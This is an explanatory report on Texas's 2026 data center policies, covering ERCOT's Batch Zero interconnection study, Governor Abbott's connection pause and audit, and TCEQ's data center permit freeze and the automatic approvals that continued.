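The exemption saves a company $50 million on $800 million worth of servers, as much as the deposit on a 1 GW site. A widely reported estimate puts the total cost to the state at $3.2 billion over two years. Repeal would bring in less than that if some developers built elsewhere instead.

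This cost falls on the state budget, not on electric bills, so the PUCT can't do anything about it. Abbott pledged in his June letter to work with the Legislature to repeal the exemption, which would require a bill in the 2027 session.

### Whether charging would have been enough

Wayne Christian, a Republican who helps regulate the state's oil and gas industry, praised Abbott's June letter the day it was issued. In the Railroad Commission of Texas' *Wayne Christian Backs Abbott's Data Center Measures to Protect Texans, Grid Reliability* (2026), he called it an alternative to "fear-driven bans." There is a good case that Texas should have stopped at the letter's measures. If the price of reserving power is high enough, developers without financing or customers will drop out, and officials don't have to guess which projects are real. A 20-year minimum bill gives other customers some protection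 even if a data center sits half empty. ERCOT can still refuse to connect a site when the lines can't carry the load.

Texas also never properly tested this approach, so nobody could have known by August whether charging data centers for grid upgrades would work. Abbott ordered the connection pause more than six weeks before the PUCT adopted its connection standards, and the rule on transmission costs was still a draft.

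The main objection is that a developer can pay the PUCT's transmission charges in full without adding any generation, because those charges only pay for power lines. In his letter, Abbott implicitly conceded this by pledging to make data centers add to the state's electric capacity as well as its demand. Developers can eventually pay for new power plants, but they can't get them built quickly when turbines are scarce.

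Payments to a utility also don't reduce the amount of water data centers take from rivers and aquifers. Webb reported that in June the state couldn't say how much water was at stake because only 17% of data centers had answered its mandatory survey. The Sierra Club (2026) welcomed the proposed minimum charge but told the state that more had to be done, citing water use and air pollution from backup generators and on-site gas plants. Any savings on transmission are spread across the whole ERCOT grid, while people who live beside a data center put up with the noise and fumes.

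The objection is weakest on electricity, because a pause doesn't add generation either, and ERCOT could have charged for new connections while limiting them to what the grid could serve. It is much stronger on water and local consent. In June, observers interviewed for E&E News' *Texas governor talks tough on data centers, calls for clampdown* doubted that rules prompted by Abbott's letter would derail the coming wave of data centers. That was no reason for people worried about electric bills to reject the rules, since data centers that pay enough can make everyone else's power cheaper, but it meant the rules would not help people who didn't want a data center next door.

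## Studying connection requests in batches

Until 2026, Texas utilities studied large loads one at a time. The utility modeled how connecting the new customer would affect the grid, proposed any upgrades and sent the results to ERCOT for approval. Its model had to include other large loads that had finished their studies and signed connection agreements, but it could leave out most of those that hadn't. The results therefore became outdated if another nearby project signed first.

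When a newly signed project used up capacity that an earlier study had counted as free, the utility had to repeat the study. *ERCOT Large Load Batch Study Update* (Billo, 2026) called this a "restudy loop." A project could need another study whenever a new request affected the same circuit, because ERCOT had no way to reserve capacity for projects still waiting to switch on.

On June 18, the PUCT approved a different method, under which ERCOT would study all the qualifying projects together, divide the available capacity among them and reserve each project's share. In a June explainer, ERCOT (2026) said no other independent grid operator in the country had done this for large customers.

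### What the engineers test

For Batch Zero, ERCOT planned to model the grid for each year from 2028 to 2032 and look for conditions that the equipment couldn't handle. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Interconnection Study Scope* (2026) covers a period with no solar power, the summer peak, and the fall, when utilities take lines out of service for maintenance.

The most basic problem is an overloaded line or transformer. A grid that works when all its equipment is running may still fail the test, because when a line breaks, its power shifts immediately onto neighboring lines. The engineers remove a line from the model and check the rest, then remove combinations such as a power plant and a line. If something overloads, ERCOT has to find an upgrade or give the new customers less power.

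Voltage can also collapse when an area draws more power than its lines can bring in. ERCOT raises demand in the model step by step to see how close the area is to that point. Voltage has to remain stable when demand is 5% above the expected peak, even with one piece of equipment out of service, and when demand is 2.5% above the peak after more serious failures.

The engineers also simulate faults and add up the large loads that would disconnect. If a region could lose more than 3,200 MW of load at once, ERCOT reduces the allotments of the projects under study there until the total is within the limit. A data center could therefore get less power than it asked for even if the lines could carry the full amount.

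These tests don't establish whether Texas will have enough power plants. ERCOT may make supply meet demand in its model by adding proposed plants that haven't yet met its usual requirements. An allotment for 2030 therefore means only that the planned lines should be able to carry the power.

### Who could enter Batch Zero

ERCOT planned to sort large loads into three groups. Base load would keep the power levels already approved for it, studied load would share the remaining capacity, and excluded load would have to wait for a later batch. Under the rules in ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), any large load already running by July 10 counts as base load.

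Most unbuilt projects needed a complete set of valid studies to qualify as base load. They also needed land, financial security and an arrangement to pay for their link to the grid. Beyond that, a developer could show that it was ready to build in either of two ways:

- It had ordered all equipment that takes at least 18 months to arrive and authorized construction of its link. It also had to be the future user of the site or have a customer under contract for at least five years.
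- It had any local government approvals it needed, plus binding contracts with a general contractor and a substation builder.

The second option didn't require a customer, so some of the 65 GW that ERCOT considers most likely to be built may be for data centers that nobody has agreed to use.

ERCOT automatically accepted studies for projects that had finished the old process and signed agreements by March 4, 2026. For projects that finished between then and July 10, it checked the studies in date order. A study was valid only if it had included every earlier project in the same area. A project whose study had missed one could still enter as studied load.

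The requirements for studied load were less strict. A project needed at least one ERCOT-approved study, the deposit of $50,000 per megawatt, and at least an option to buy or lease the land. Its planned switch-on date had to be in 2028 or later.

ERCOT relied heavily on sworn statements that developers gave to their utilities, which reported to ERCOT. Only some claims, such as control of the land, needed documents from the start. ERCOT could ask for more evidence until April 2027 and remove a project if a statement was materially false. It had planned to make these checks while the study was running, according to *Data Center Industry Responds in Wake of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (Warner and Thornton, 2026).

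Each developer also had to disclose any similar request in Texas that might replace the one in the batch. This included any request whose approval would lead the developer to withdraw the batch request, move its connection point, delay the project's full operation by at least a year or change the project's size by 20% or more. Disclosure didn't disqualify either request. A company that wanted one 500 MW campus could keep four candidate sites in the batch if all four met the entry rules, but it would have to deposit $100 million if they were included as studied load.

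### How ERCOT would share the capacity

ERCOT would first set aside power for base load and then divide the rest among the studied loads. It planned to use software that searches for power levels the grid can support without overloading equipment, even after a failure. The study scope names the software but gives no formula for choosing between two data centers that strain the same line.

Each studied load would get a separate allotment for every year from 2028 to 2032, and the allotment could not fall from one year to the next. If the grid could supply a site with 300 MW in 2028, 250 MW in 2029 and 400 MW in 2030, the developer would get 250 MW in both 2028 and 2029 and 400 MW in 2030.

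Shares also had a minimum of 100 MW, or 90% of the request for a site that wanted 100 MW or less. If a site's share fell below the minimum in any year, ERCOT would set it to zero for that year and all earlier ones. This spares developers from opening a large campus with very little power, but it can leave capacity idle because ERCOT did not plan to give the leftover megawatts to anyone else.

Developers of studied loads could ask for more power in exchange for accepting limits. Suppose a site wants 500 MW but the grid can reliably supply only 200 MW:

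- **An ordinary customer** can use up to 200 MW.
- **A customer that lets ERCOT cut its demand** can use up to 500 MW when nearby lines have room, but ERCOT can reduce it to 200 MW when they don't. ERCOT expected to need 8 to 12 months to build the systems for this option.
- **A customer with its own 250 MW power plant** can use up to 450 MW while the plant is running, as long as it takes no more than 200 MW from the grid. ERCOT may set a lower total if losing the plant could destabilize the area.

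The minimum allotment doesn't apply to either flexible option, so a site could join with no guaranteed grid power.

### An illustration with three projects

In this example with invented numbers, a line has 600 MW of spare capacity, and projects A, B and C each want 400 MW from it.

Under the old process, the utilities study each project separately. They find enough room for each of the three, because none has signed an agreement yet. A signs first and takes 400 MW, so the utilities repeat the studies for B and C and find 200 MW left for either project. C signs next and takes it, so the utilities study B a third time and find nothing left. They have now done six studies for three projects.

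In a batch, ERCOT models all 1,200 MW together and sees that the line is 600 MW short. It plans one upgrade, which will take until 2031, and divides the existing 600 MW among the projects in the meantime. The table is based on equal shares for projects with the same status, which the rules don't guarantee.

| Project | Request (MW) | One at a time: MW before upgrade | Batch: MW before upgrade | Batch with A as base load: MW before upgrade |
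|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| B | 400 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| C | 400 | 200 | 200 | 100 |

Studying the three projects together doesn't add capacity, so they get 600 MW in total every time. But it saves five studies and lets ERCOT plan an upgrade big enough for all three. If A is base load, B and C each receive exactly the minimum. A slightly uneven split, such as 120 MW for B and 80 MW for C, would leave C with nothing until 2031, and its 80 MW would go unused.

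### The timetable before August 3

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| July 10, 2026 | Developers submit their computer models and finish any studies they need to qualify |
| July 24, 2026 | Utilities send ERCOT the project information and confirm that developers have posted deposits |
| August 7, 2026 | ERCOT tells utilities how it has classified each project |
| August 31, 2026 | Developers correct faulty models, and ERCOT settles the list of projects |
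| October 31, 2026 | Utilities propose grid upgrades |
| April 9, 2027 | ERCOT reports the yearly allotments |
| Second quarter of 2027 | Developers sign connection agreements or leave the batch |
| Fall 2027 | ERCOT publishes the final plan for new transmission |

The schedule had slipped before Abbott intervened. Foley & Lardner described an earlier draft that set a deadline of January 29, 2027 for the allotments, ten weeks sooner. When Abbott ordered the connection pause, ERCOT was four days from sending the classification notices, which it then postponed.

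ERCOT expected to start taking applications for the next group, Batch 1, in the summer of 2027. In February it had planned to run later batches about every six months. But a developer who missed Batch Zero could be delayed by much more than six months, because Batch Zero projects would keep their reserved capacity. Webb reported that those projects could take most of the grid's available capacity through 2032, and that later projects might have to wait years for new lines.

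### Objections to the design

In its announcement of the PUCT's approval, ERCOT (2026) promised to "fairly allocate" the available capacity. Developers disagreed about what was fair, largely depending on how far along their own projects were. The rules drew more than 290 written comments, and ERCOT answered many of the early ones in its *Batch Zero Process for Large Load Interconnections* (2026).

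Developers with finished studies wanted a guarantee that ERCOT wouldn't reopen them. Crusoe, which builds AI data centers, argued that some companies had already signed agreements, ordered equipment and begun construction, relying on ERCOT's approval. ERCOT denied that it was changing past decisions and said it was setting entry criteria for a new process. But it still added automatic acceptance of older studies, which gave many of these developers what they wanted.

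So the argument shifted to the cutoff date. Several companies asked ERCOT to replace March 4 with a date in June or July, and one of them, Cholla, eventually asked only for March 17. ERCOT kept March 4. Projects that finished after that date could still qualify as base load, but only if their studies passed the check against earlier projects.

IREN, a data center company, proposed ranking projects by when they had first asked a utility for power. ERCOT replied that it didn't have those dates and that a first inquiry was weak evidence that a project was serious. This is a good answer, but the approval dates ERCOT chose depended partly on how quickly the utility and ERCOT worked through their backlogs, so a serious developer could miss the cutoff because its utility was slow.

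ERCOT was less sympathetic to projects with no approved study. Two energy companies asked it to admit projects to Batch Zero if they had already met the criteria for its 2026 transmission plan. ERCOT refused, saying the batch was mainly for developers who had submitted studies and become stuck in the approval process. It also confirmed that there would be no route outside the batches, and turned down a request to put projects of national interest first because it saw no legal basis for this.

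The entry rules favored well-funded developers as well as those who had started early. A company with an investment-grade credit rating could back its deposit with a corporate guarantee, while a smaller one without a highly rated parent needed cash or a bank's letter of credit. The deposit for a 500 MW studied load was $25 million. Developers seeking base-load status also had to order equipment or sign construction contracts by late July, before ERCOT told them whether they had qualified.

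Schaper Energy Consulting called an early version of this requirement circular because developers had to commit capital without knowing how much power they would get. ERCOT answered that even a fast project takes 18 to 24 months to build, so a developer that hadn't started wouldn't be ready on time. In New Project Media's *Seyfarth partner dissects ERCOT’s Batch Zero proposal’s importance for near-term projects*, a lawyer named Cottrell described the design as a trade in which developers accept cost and commitment in return for speed and certainty. A process meant to screen out speculation can hardly avoid favoring developers who can afford to commit, but it also screens out some small, serious companies.

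How much certainty developers would get in return was also in dispute. ERCOT planned to rerun the model once developers had signed or withdrawn, leaving out the projects that had left, but only to revise the list of upgrades. The remaining projects would keep their allotments. The energy developer CCR argued in *ERCOT Batch Load Study Process Withdrawal Risks* (2026) that keeping those allotments might not be possible, because a project's withdrawal can overload a line that wasn't overloaded before.

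A large customer near one end of a line may use power that would otherwise flow along it, so the line can overload if that customer drops out. CCR modeled two 750 MW sites in different places on the Texas grid. With both connected, nothing overloaded. When one dropped out, a line exceeded its limit, and the grid could serve only 375 MW of the 750 MW that the other site's developer would already have signed for. The shortfall would last until a new upgrade was ready, which CCR assumed would take three years.

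CCR presented this example as a simplified demonstration, not a forecast, and it doesn't show how often the problem would occur. ERCOT kept the fixed allotments in the final rules. Its second run of the model should reveal such an overload and identify an upgrade, but the new line wouldn't be available by 2028. CCR warned that if no power plant could relieve the overload in the meantime, ERCOT might have to cut power to customers in an emergency.

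## Halting grid connections to audit the projects

On August 3 Abbott wrote to PUCT chairman Thomas Gleeson and ERCOT president Pablo Vegas, ordering a "comprehensive verification and audit" of the data centers in ERCOT's interconnection process. They could not approve any more data centers to move forward until the audit was complete. Abbott set no deadline, according to *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Gibson Dunn.

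Part of the audit was a check on whether projects met existing rules. Abbott also wanted new information from every data center project. The Office of the Texas Governor listed five subjects:

- public money, including any tax incentives, grants or abatements the project has received or expects
- power, including projected annual and peak use and any progress toward on-site generation
- water, including projected use, sources and the type of cooling
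- effects on neighbors, such as noise, light and traffic, and what the developer will do about them
- the project's owners and anyone else with a controlling interest

Abbott said that a project that failed to comply with state law or PUCT and ERCOT requirements "must be denied connection to the Texas grid." He cited the poor response to a state survey of water and power use as a reason for the audit.

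### Moving the checks ahead of the study

That afternoon, ERCOT told utilities in *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026) that it would not send out the Batch Zero classifications due on August 7. It paused the study and stopped giving data centers and crypto mines of 75 MW or more permission to switch on. Seventeen projects that had cleared every other step now had to wait.

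ERCOT needed the PUCT's permission to miss its deadlines, because they were part of the Batch Zero rules that the commission had approved in June. On August 10 it asked for three good-cause exceptions, which allow it to depart from a rule for a stated reason. The commissioners granted all three unanimously on August 20, according to Nguyen, in *Public Utility Commission of Texas Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Deadline Extensions*. As a result, ERCOT could:

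- classify projects provisionally by August 31 and finally after the audit
- include provisional base-load projects in its quarterly stability assessments
- report faults in developers' computer models after August 7, as long as it gave each developer the usual 24 days to fix them

The stability assessments test whether the grid will stay stable as new power plants and large loads come online, and a large load must go through one before it can switch on. Six projects totaling 1,959 MW were due to enter the August assessment and start up in early 2027. Without the exception, they would have missed their dates even if they passed the audit. So would up to 17 other projects, totaling 6,874 MW, that could enter the November assessment.

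ERCOT then missed the August 31 date too because it needed more time to validate its data, according to *Delayed Issuance of Batch Zero Conditional Classifications* (2026). It sent the provisional classifications to utilities on September 3. A project's place in Batch Zero could depend on passing the audit, correcting its computer model or obtaining its own exception from the PUCT, according to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026). Developers could dispute a decision to exclude their project or move it from base load to studied load.

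ERCOT was stricter with developers' requests for exceptions than the PUCT had been with ERCOT's own. It received 41 requests in July and by August 20 had decided not to pursue at least 27, most of them from projects with no qualifying study. It was willing to consider 11, nine of which were about the deposit deadline.

ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026) reports that ERCOT's general counsel, Chad Seely, told an emergency PUCT meeting on August 14 that the checks ERCOT had planned for the study were moving "to the front of the line." Abbott's order also added the questions about communities and stopped finished projects from switching on in the meantime.

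The engineering argument for checking first is reasonable. If ERCOT's model includes a 500 MW project that nobody will build, ERCOT may reserve capacity that a real project could have used, or plan a line that Texas doesn't need. Gleeson said the audit would give people more confidence in Batch Zero. But ERCOT could have removed bad projects during the study, as it had planned. It also needed the study to find out how much new load the lines can carry. Abbott justified the order by warning about reliability, but its first effect was to delay the study, which is the main analysis of that problem.

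By August 14, at least 43 companies building data centers had publicly endorsed Abbott's approach. Besides the political benefit, serious developers had a practical reason to do so, since Batch Zero projects compete for limited capacity and each disqualification could leave more for the rest. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told The Texas Tribune that the audit could "showcase the good actors" if regulators did it correctly and quickly.

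The timing also suited Abbott, because ERCOT's schedule put the results, and any refusals based on them, after the November 3 election. A political analyst interviewed by The Texas Tribune called the audit and the companies' support for it a "political balancing act." But ERCOT had many documents to collect, so the December date is not evidence that it planned around the election.

### How many projects the audit covered

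Published counts ranged from 250 to more than 1,800, mainly because they covered different groups of projects.

| Date in 2026 | Projects | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| August 3 | More than 1,800 | Everything in ERCOT's queue |
| August 14 | 250 to 300 | Batch Zero projects whose eligibility ERCOT would verify |
| August 20 | More than 400 | Batch Zero projects plus medium-sized data centers and crypto mines |
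| November 5 | 465 | Projects that ERCOT asked about their effects on communities |

When Abbott issued the order, it wasn't clear whether he wanted ERCOT to audit the whole queue. ERCOT officials told the PUCT on August 14 that they would verify only the projects in Batch Zero. About 90% of these were data centers, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

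The number rose the following week because ERCOT would also send questions to data centers and crypto mines that had requested at least 25 MW but less than 75 MW. KWBU's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) put the combined total at more than 400. ERCOT had counted 157 of these medium loads in April. Subtracting them from the final total of 465 leaves 308 larger projects, close to the August estimate.

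The figure of 1,800 projects doesn't match the breakdown that Vegas gave lawmakers in August. That breakdown had only 688 projects, although their requests totaled slightly more power than the 474 GW attributed to the 1,800. The higher count may treat phases of one campus as separate projects, but Vegas's presentation doesn't explain the difference.

By either count, ERCOT was verifying less than half of the projects in the queue. The 362 projects that Vegas listed as ineligible for Batch Zero had to wait for a later batch anyway, so checking them was less urgent. But they account for about 294 GW, and the audit therefore can't establish how much of the 474 GW in Abbott's letter is speculative.

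### Which projects escaped

Foley & Lardner had expected the pause to cover data centers of every size, but ERCOT applied it only to those of 75 MW or more. Utilities could keep connecting medium loads, from 25 MW to just under 75 MW, while the developers answered ERCOT's questions. Developers of the 157 medium loads in the April count had requested about 8.8 GW in total, more than the 6.6 GW that the 17 finished projects would eventually draw. Neither the pause nor the questions applied to data centers below 25 MW.

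Projects under construction that already had approval to connect could also proceed, according to Texas Public Radio's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). So could self-powered data centers and those outside ERCOT's territory, such as the one Meta was building in El Paso.

ERCOT could still let factories and other large users switch on, but the few in Batch Zero had to go through verification and wait for the delayed study.

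### Checking who belongs in Batch Zero

The law firm Pillsbury (2026) described the audit as having two parts, an eligibility check and the collection of information about communities. Most large data centers had to go through both.

The eligibility check tested the sworn statements that developers had used to enter Batch Zero. ERCOT planned to start sending questions around the end of August to the utilities for every project in the batch that had not switched on. If an answer didn't match the developer's earlier statement, ERCOT had to tell the developer and give it a chance to explain. October and November were for further questions and corrections.

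In its August presentation, ERCOT gave examples of the evidence it might request. If a developer swore it had ordered equipment, ERCOT could ask for purchase orders and delivery schedules. If the developer said it had a customer, ERCOT could ask for a binding contract. A letter of credit or bank statement could confirm the developer's deposit. For projects that had to disclose corporate affiliates, ERCOT might ask for organizational charts and ownership records.

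ERCOT could also inspect the sites of some base-load projects, but only those due to switch on before April 1, 2027. This limit makes sense because a site that will need power within months should already have buildings, a substation and a lot of equipment. A site planned for 2030 may still be an empty field, whether or not the developer is serious.

A project that fails the check, or whose developer doesn't respond, loses its place in Batch Zero. This penalty may be milder than Abbott's language suggested. ERCOT decided that one group of projects didn't qualify as already running, as their developers had claimed, and offered the developers 14 business days to submit new evidence. If they missed the deadline, their projects could not connect until ERCOT studied them in a later process. A developer that lost its place could therefore wait years for power but still get it eventually.

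By December 6 ERCOT had not published the number of projects that passed.

### Why developers answered this time

ERCOT sent the questions about communities separately. Weber (2026) reported its plans for the survey in mid-September in *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*. On November 5, ERCOT told the PUCT that 93% of the 465 projects had responded, according to The Gilmer Mirror. ERCOT considered this enough for "a statistically meaningful analysis."

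An earlier state survey had drawn few responses. In April the PUCT began asking about water and electricity use in a survey developed with the Texas Water Development Board. It notified 377 companies and received 28 responses, or 7%, The Texas Tribune reported. State Representative Brad Buckley, a Republican on the House Natural Resources Committee, called participation "pretty pathetic." Other accounts put the response at 17% in June and as low as 28% in September. Those two figures are shares of data centers, and one company may run several, so they don't necessarily conflict with the 7%. The highest of the three figures is less than a third of ERCOT's response rate.

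The most obvious explanation is that ERCOT controlled the grid connections developers wanted. An operating data center already has its power, so its owner could ignore the water survey without an immediate loss. A developer waiting for a connection had to worry that it would lose a place on the grid if it didn't respond, and Abbott had publicly threatened to refuse projects that didn't comply.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the medium loads didn't need a place in Batch Zero and could connect during the pause. Even if all 32 missing responses were theirs, 80% of them would have answered, assuming there were still about 157. ERCOT's documents mention only a modest consequence for ignoring these questions, which was that a confidential version of the final report would identify the projects that did so. Some owners of medium loads may have feared that Abbott or the PUCT would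 extend the pause to them.

ERCOT also had a better way to reach developers, because it sent its questions through the utilities that were already dealing with each of them about a connection. The PUCT has no register of data centers, a gap Gleeson had asked lawmakers to fix, and may not have contacted the right person at every company.

The questions may also have been easier to answer because ERCOT asked developers what they expected to use, while a company with a running data center would have to report what it was actually using. Disclosing a forecast is less embarrassing than disclosing actual use, and the public can't hold a company to its forecast for several years.

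Texas can't assume that the water board would get a 93% response by copying ERCOT's questionnaire. The result suggests that the state should ask for information while a developer still needs an approval, and make continued reporting a condition of that approval so that the state keeps its leverage after the data center opens.

### Verified facts and reported plans

ERCOT can verify many facts about a project's current state, such as whether its developer controls the land, has paid a deposit and has signed contracts. But most of what Abbott wanted to know about communities concerns the future. The table gives examples of evidence an auditor could check before a data center opens and what would remain uncertain. It does not list what ERCOT checked.

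| Subject | Evidence available now | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness | Land documents, deposits and equipment orders | Whether the data center opens on time |
| Public money | Signed tax agreements | Incentives the company seeks later |
| Power | Orders for on-site generators | Actual annual and peak use |
| Water | Supply contracts and cooling designs | Use during a hot, dry summer |
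| Neighbors | Site plans and promised setbacks | Noise and traffic once the site is running |
| Ownership | Corporate records | Whether the owner sells the project |

Developers have a reason to understate their water use and overstate the power they will supply themselves. In August, Seely said ERCOT was working with a consultant on ways to verify some of the answers. Unless the final report separates verified answers from unverified ones, readers will have trouble judging how reliable the totals are.

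The 93% response rate measures how many projects replied, not whether their replies were complete or accurate. If the 32 projects that didn't reply average about 630 MW, as Batch Zero projects do, they would need about 20 GW, more than twice what ERCOT had approved to switch on by July. If they were all medium loads, they would need less than 2 GW. ERCOT can settle this by publishing how much power they requested.

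Unverified answers are still useful. Even a rough total of expected water use by county would help planners decide which places to examine first. The state can identify a problem without perfect data if developers' own estimates already exceed the local supply.

But the answers alone don't determine which projects Texas should refuse. The eligibility check has tests that a project can fail, such as whether it had posted its deposit. For most of the community questions, Abbott asked for information without setting limits. If a developer truthfully reports that it will draw heavily on a stressed aquifer, accept every available tax break and build close to its neighbors' homes, the order gives ERCOT no standard for rejecting the project on those grounds.

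ERCOT's Seely told the PUCT that the audit was meant to produce findings for the commission, the Legislature and the governor's office. Luke Metzger, who runs the advocacy group Environment Texas, welcomed the questions but said Texas had to use the answers to develop safeguards. If lawmakers don't do that, the audit may remove some unready projects but leave those that residents object to most, because a well-funded developer can meet every entry requirement and still cause problems for people nearby.

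### The pause and Batch Zero's new timetable

As of December 6, the connection pause was still in force and ERCOT had not released either of its two reports, one on eligibility and one on communities. It plans to file them on December 10, and the PUCT is due to discuss them on December 17.

Grid connections didn't resume when the permit freeze ended in November, because ERCOT had made permission to switch on depend on the eligibility check, which was not complete. The 17 finished projects also had to pass that check and answer the community questions.

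Filing the reports could satisfy the condition for ending the pause, but neither Abbott nor ERCOT had set a date for approvals to resume. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott, promised during the campaign to keep approvals paused until lawmakers pass new rules. In August she complained that Abbott's pause "could be for one day." The pause has now lasted four months, within ERCOT's early estimate that verification would take several months but less than nine.

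The batch study will take longer to recover. On August 14 Seely was still aiming to deliver the results in April, but six days later he told the PUCT, "We will not have the study done by April 9, 2027," according to Utility Dive (2026).

| Step | Before the pause | As of early December |
|---|---|---|
| Classify projects | August 7, 2026 | Provisional on September 3; final after verification |
| Report on eligibility | No separate report planned | December 10, 2026 |
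| PUCT discussion of the audit | None planned | December 17, 2026 |
| Report yearly allotments | April 9, 2027 | Later than April 9; no new date |
| Publish the final transmission plan | Fall 2027 | No revised date, but depends on the allotments |

The original schedule left eight months between classification and the allotments. If ERCOT needs as long after the December 17 meeting, developers will learn in about August 2027 how much power they can have. ERCOT might finish sooner, because it will already have done checks it had planned for those eight months. Julien Dumoulin-Smith, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, warned that the legislative session could cause further delay. Lawmakers will meet while ERCOT is trying to finish the study, and any change they make to the rules for large loads could force it to revise the list of projects again.

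## Halting environmental permits, and the legal power to do so

On September 21, seven weeks into the connection pause, Abbott wrote to Kelly Keel, TCEQ's executive director, and told the agency to halt all permits for data centers. ERCOT's audit had given him no control over data centers that did not request power from ERCOT, so developers could still build in El Paso or burn gas on site for power.

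### The condition for resuming permits

Abbott described the end of the freeze in three ways. KTRH's *Governor Abbott Halts Data Center Permits* (2026) carried his announcement that the halt would last until ERCOT completed its audit. In his quoted statement, he said the data centers had to complete that audit and a second one by the Texas Water Development Board. Other state agencies had to withhold approvals only until officials had the information they wanted.

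These conditions could have produced different end dates. ERCOT planned to report its findings in December. If the freeze ended for each data center once it complied, a developer that answered every question in October could have asked for its permit immediately. If officials only had to collect the information, the freeze could end before anyone had analyzed or published it. Abbott's office roughly took the last view in November.

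Abbott also told TCEQ to use the audit information in its permit decisions and to report on its compliance by October 19, San Angelo LIVE! reported. He gave this as his reason for the freeze, since the agency couldn't consider information that nobody had collected yet. But some of his standards were hard to apply. For instance, data centers had to comply with setback requirements, but Abbott had left the Legislature to write new ones.

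### What the permits allow

A large data center can need many approvals from TCEQ. *Find, Track & Challenge TCEQ Permits for Data Centers* (Guerra and Rose, 2026), a July presentation for residents, listed water rights, wastewater, fuel storage and hazardous waste, as well as a protection plan for sites over the Edwards Aquifer. The dispute over the freeze was mostly about air and stormwater permits.

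Air permits cover gas turbines and diesel generators, and the process for getting one depends on how much the site could emit. A company typically has to complete an extensive environmental review and give local people a chance to take part before building a major source of pollution, according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners*. Smaller sources can use minor permits, which involve much less scrutiny. Floodlight found that dozens of data centers, including Stargate in Abilene, had built large power sources with little or no public notice by getting minor permits first.

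Public Citizen (2026) described a similar sequence in testimony to a Texas House committee in August. Vantage, which is building two data centers in San Antonio, got minor permits for some of its backup generators and applied for more after construction had begun. Neighbors get no notice of minor permits and no opportunity to comment on them.

The environmental lawyer Hester (2026) writes that TCEQ has authorized 7.65 GW of gas-fired generation on a single ranch in Pecos County to supply data centers directly. That is more than the 4.4 GW that all of ERCOT's approved large loads drew at their peaks in July. In February, the agency approved 90 gas turbines for Project Matador, outside Amarillo, and a month later the developer applied to add another 5 GW.

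Stormwater permits regulate the mud and construction waste that rain washes off bare ground into streams. TCEQ has issued a general permit with standard conditions, rather than writing a separate permit for each ordinary building site. The developer of a large site files a notice of intent to be covered by it, and can then clear and grade the land as long as it controls the runoff. An engineer has little to decide, so the agency had let a computer system approve many of these notices automatically.

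### Projects that planned to avoid the grid

The freeze affected data centers that generate their own power because they still need an air permit to run a large gas plant and stormwater permit coverage to prepare the land. Before the freeze, the state had encouraged developers to bring their own power. Abbott had pledged in June to make data centers add to the state's electric capacity, and his August audit covered their progress toward on-site generation. Lahoti and Suazo (2026), in *Texas Data Center Review Delays Batch Zero*, told energy clients that the important question was increasingly how much grid power a project would need. Pillsbury advised that projects supplying some or all of their own electricity fit Abbott's policy better. A developer who followed this advice in August and applied for an air permit would have been subject to the freeze in September.

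The two policies conflicted only partly. A plant that serves a single data center relieves the grid of supplying it, but adds no electricity for anyone else unless it can also send power to the grid. It may also worsen the air and water problems that residents were complaining about. The delay was short compared with the time it takes to get turbines and build a plant. Texas could reasonably want both more on-site generation and information about how much water the plants would use.

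The freeze was a poor way to find out, though. ERCOT sent its audit questions to projects that wanted a grid connection, so the developer of a fully self-powered site could not complete the audit even if it wanted to. Its permit had to wait while other companies answered. Abbott could have avoided this by requiring applicants outside the queue to give the same information directly to TCEQ, and freezing only the permits of those that refused.

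The freeze also helped developers that already had permits. The owner of the Pecos County project could still use its 7.65 GW authorization, while a competitor with a pending application for a much smaller plant had to wait.

### How approvals continued

On October 19, the day TCEQ's compliance report was due, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, a nonprofit that researches the environmental effects of industry, published evidence that the agency was still moving data center projects forward. They had searched its public records and found 35 permitting actions since Abbott's letter. Baddour breaks these down as follows:

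- TCEQ fast-tracked 14 permits or assigned engineers to them.
- It approved stormwater coverage for 11 projects.
- It certified emissions estimates for seven.
- It issued public notices for three.

Only the 11 stormwater approvals clearly allowed developers to do something new. The 14 engineering steps and the three notices were stages in applications that TCEQ could still refuse. The seven certifications are harder to classify. In each, a developer commits to an emissions limit, which can keep a site in the minor category and so avoid a full review.

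The stormwater approvals included those for Crusoe's campus in Abilene, EdgeConneX's Cedar Creek campus, and a Caldwell County site called Caldwell Valley Technology Park, a name that doesn't identify it as a data center. TCEQ received one of the pending applications, for generators at an Edged Energy site in Dallas, on October 6, and an engineer finished the initial review three days later.

The groups also found that on September 22, the day after Abbott's letter, TCEQ mailed notices of preliminary approval for three major projects. Staff had presumably prepared the notices before the order, so the mailing is weak evidence of defiance. But the agency could have postponed the public comment periods it then opened on two of the projects.

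The stormwater approvals went through the State of Texas Environmental Electronic Reporting System (STEERS), which companies use to apply for many kinds of air and water permits and to report on their operations. The system initially approves some permits automatically, according to *TCEQ shuts down permit filing system amid data center dispute* (Foxhall, 2026). Abbott had told the agency to stop issuing permits, but nobody had stopped the system from doing so. "It seems like they forgot about it," FracTracker's Sam Law told 404 Media, a technology news site.

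TCEQ responded within two days. On October 20 its spokesman, Ryan Vise, said the agency had suspended the stormwater permits that Public Citizen had identified. By October 21 it had closed STEERS so that staff would check every application for a connection to data centers. Applicants had to submit physical applications instead, which stopped the automatic approvals but also inconvenienced companies that had nothing to do with data centers.

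The figure of 17 comes from Gault (2026), in *Portal Texas Used to ‘Rubber Stamp’ Data Centers Down*. Before the shutdown, 404 Media looked up 17 stormwater permits for data center projects and saw that TCEQ had changed their status from "active" to "suspended." The figure covers only stormwater permits and may not include every suspension.

| Count | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | All permitting actions the two groups found after September 21 | Baddour |
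| 11 | Stormwater approvals among the 35 | Baddour |
| At least 6 | New stormwater permits that Public Citizen cited on October 19 | Foxhall |
| 17 | Stormwater permits that 404 Media saw marked as suspended | Gault |

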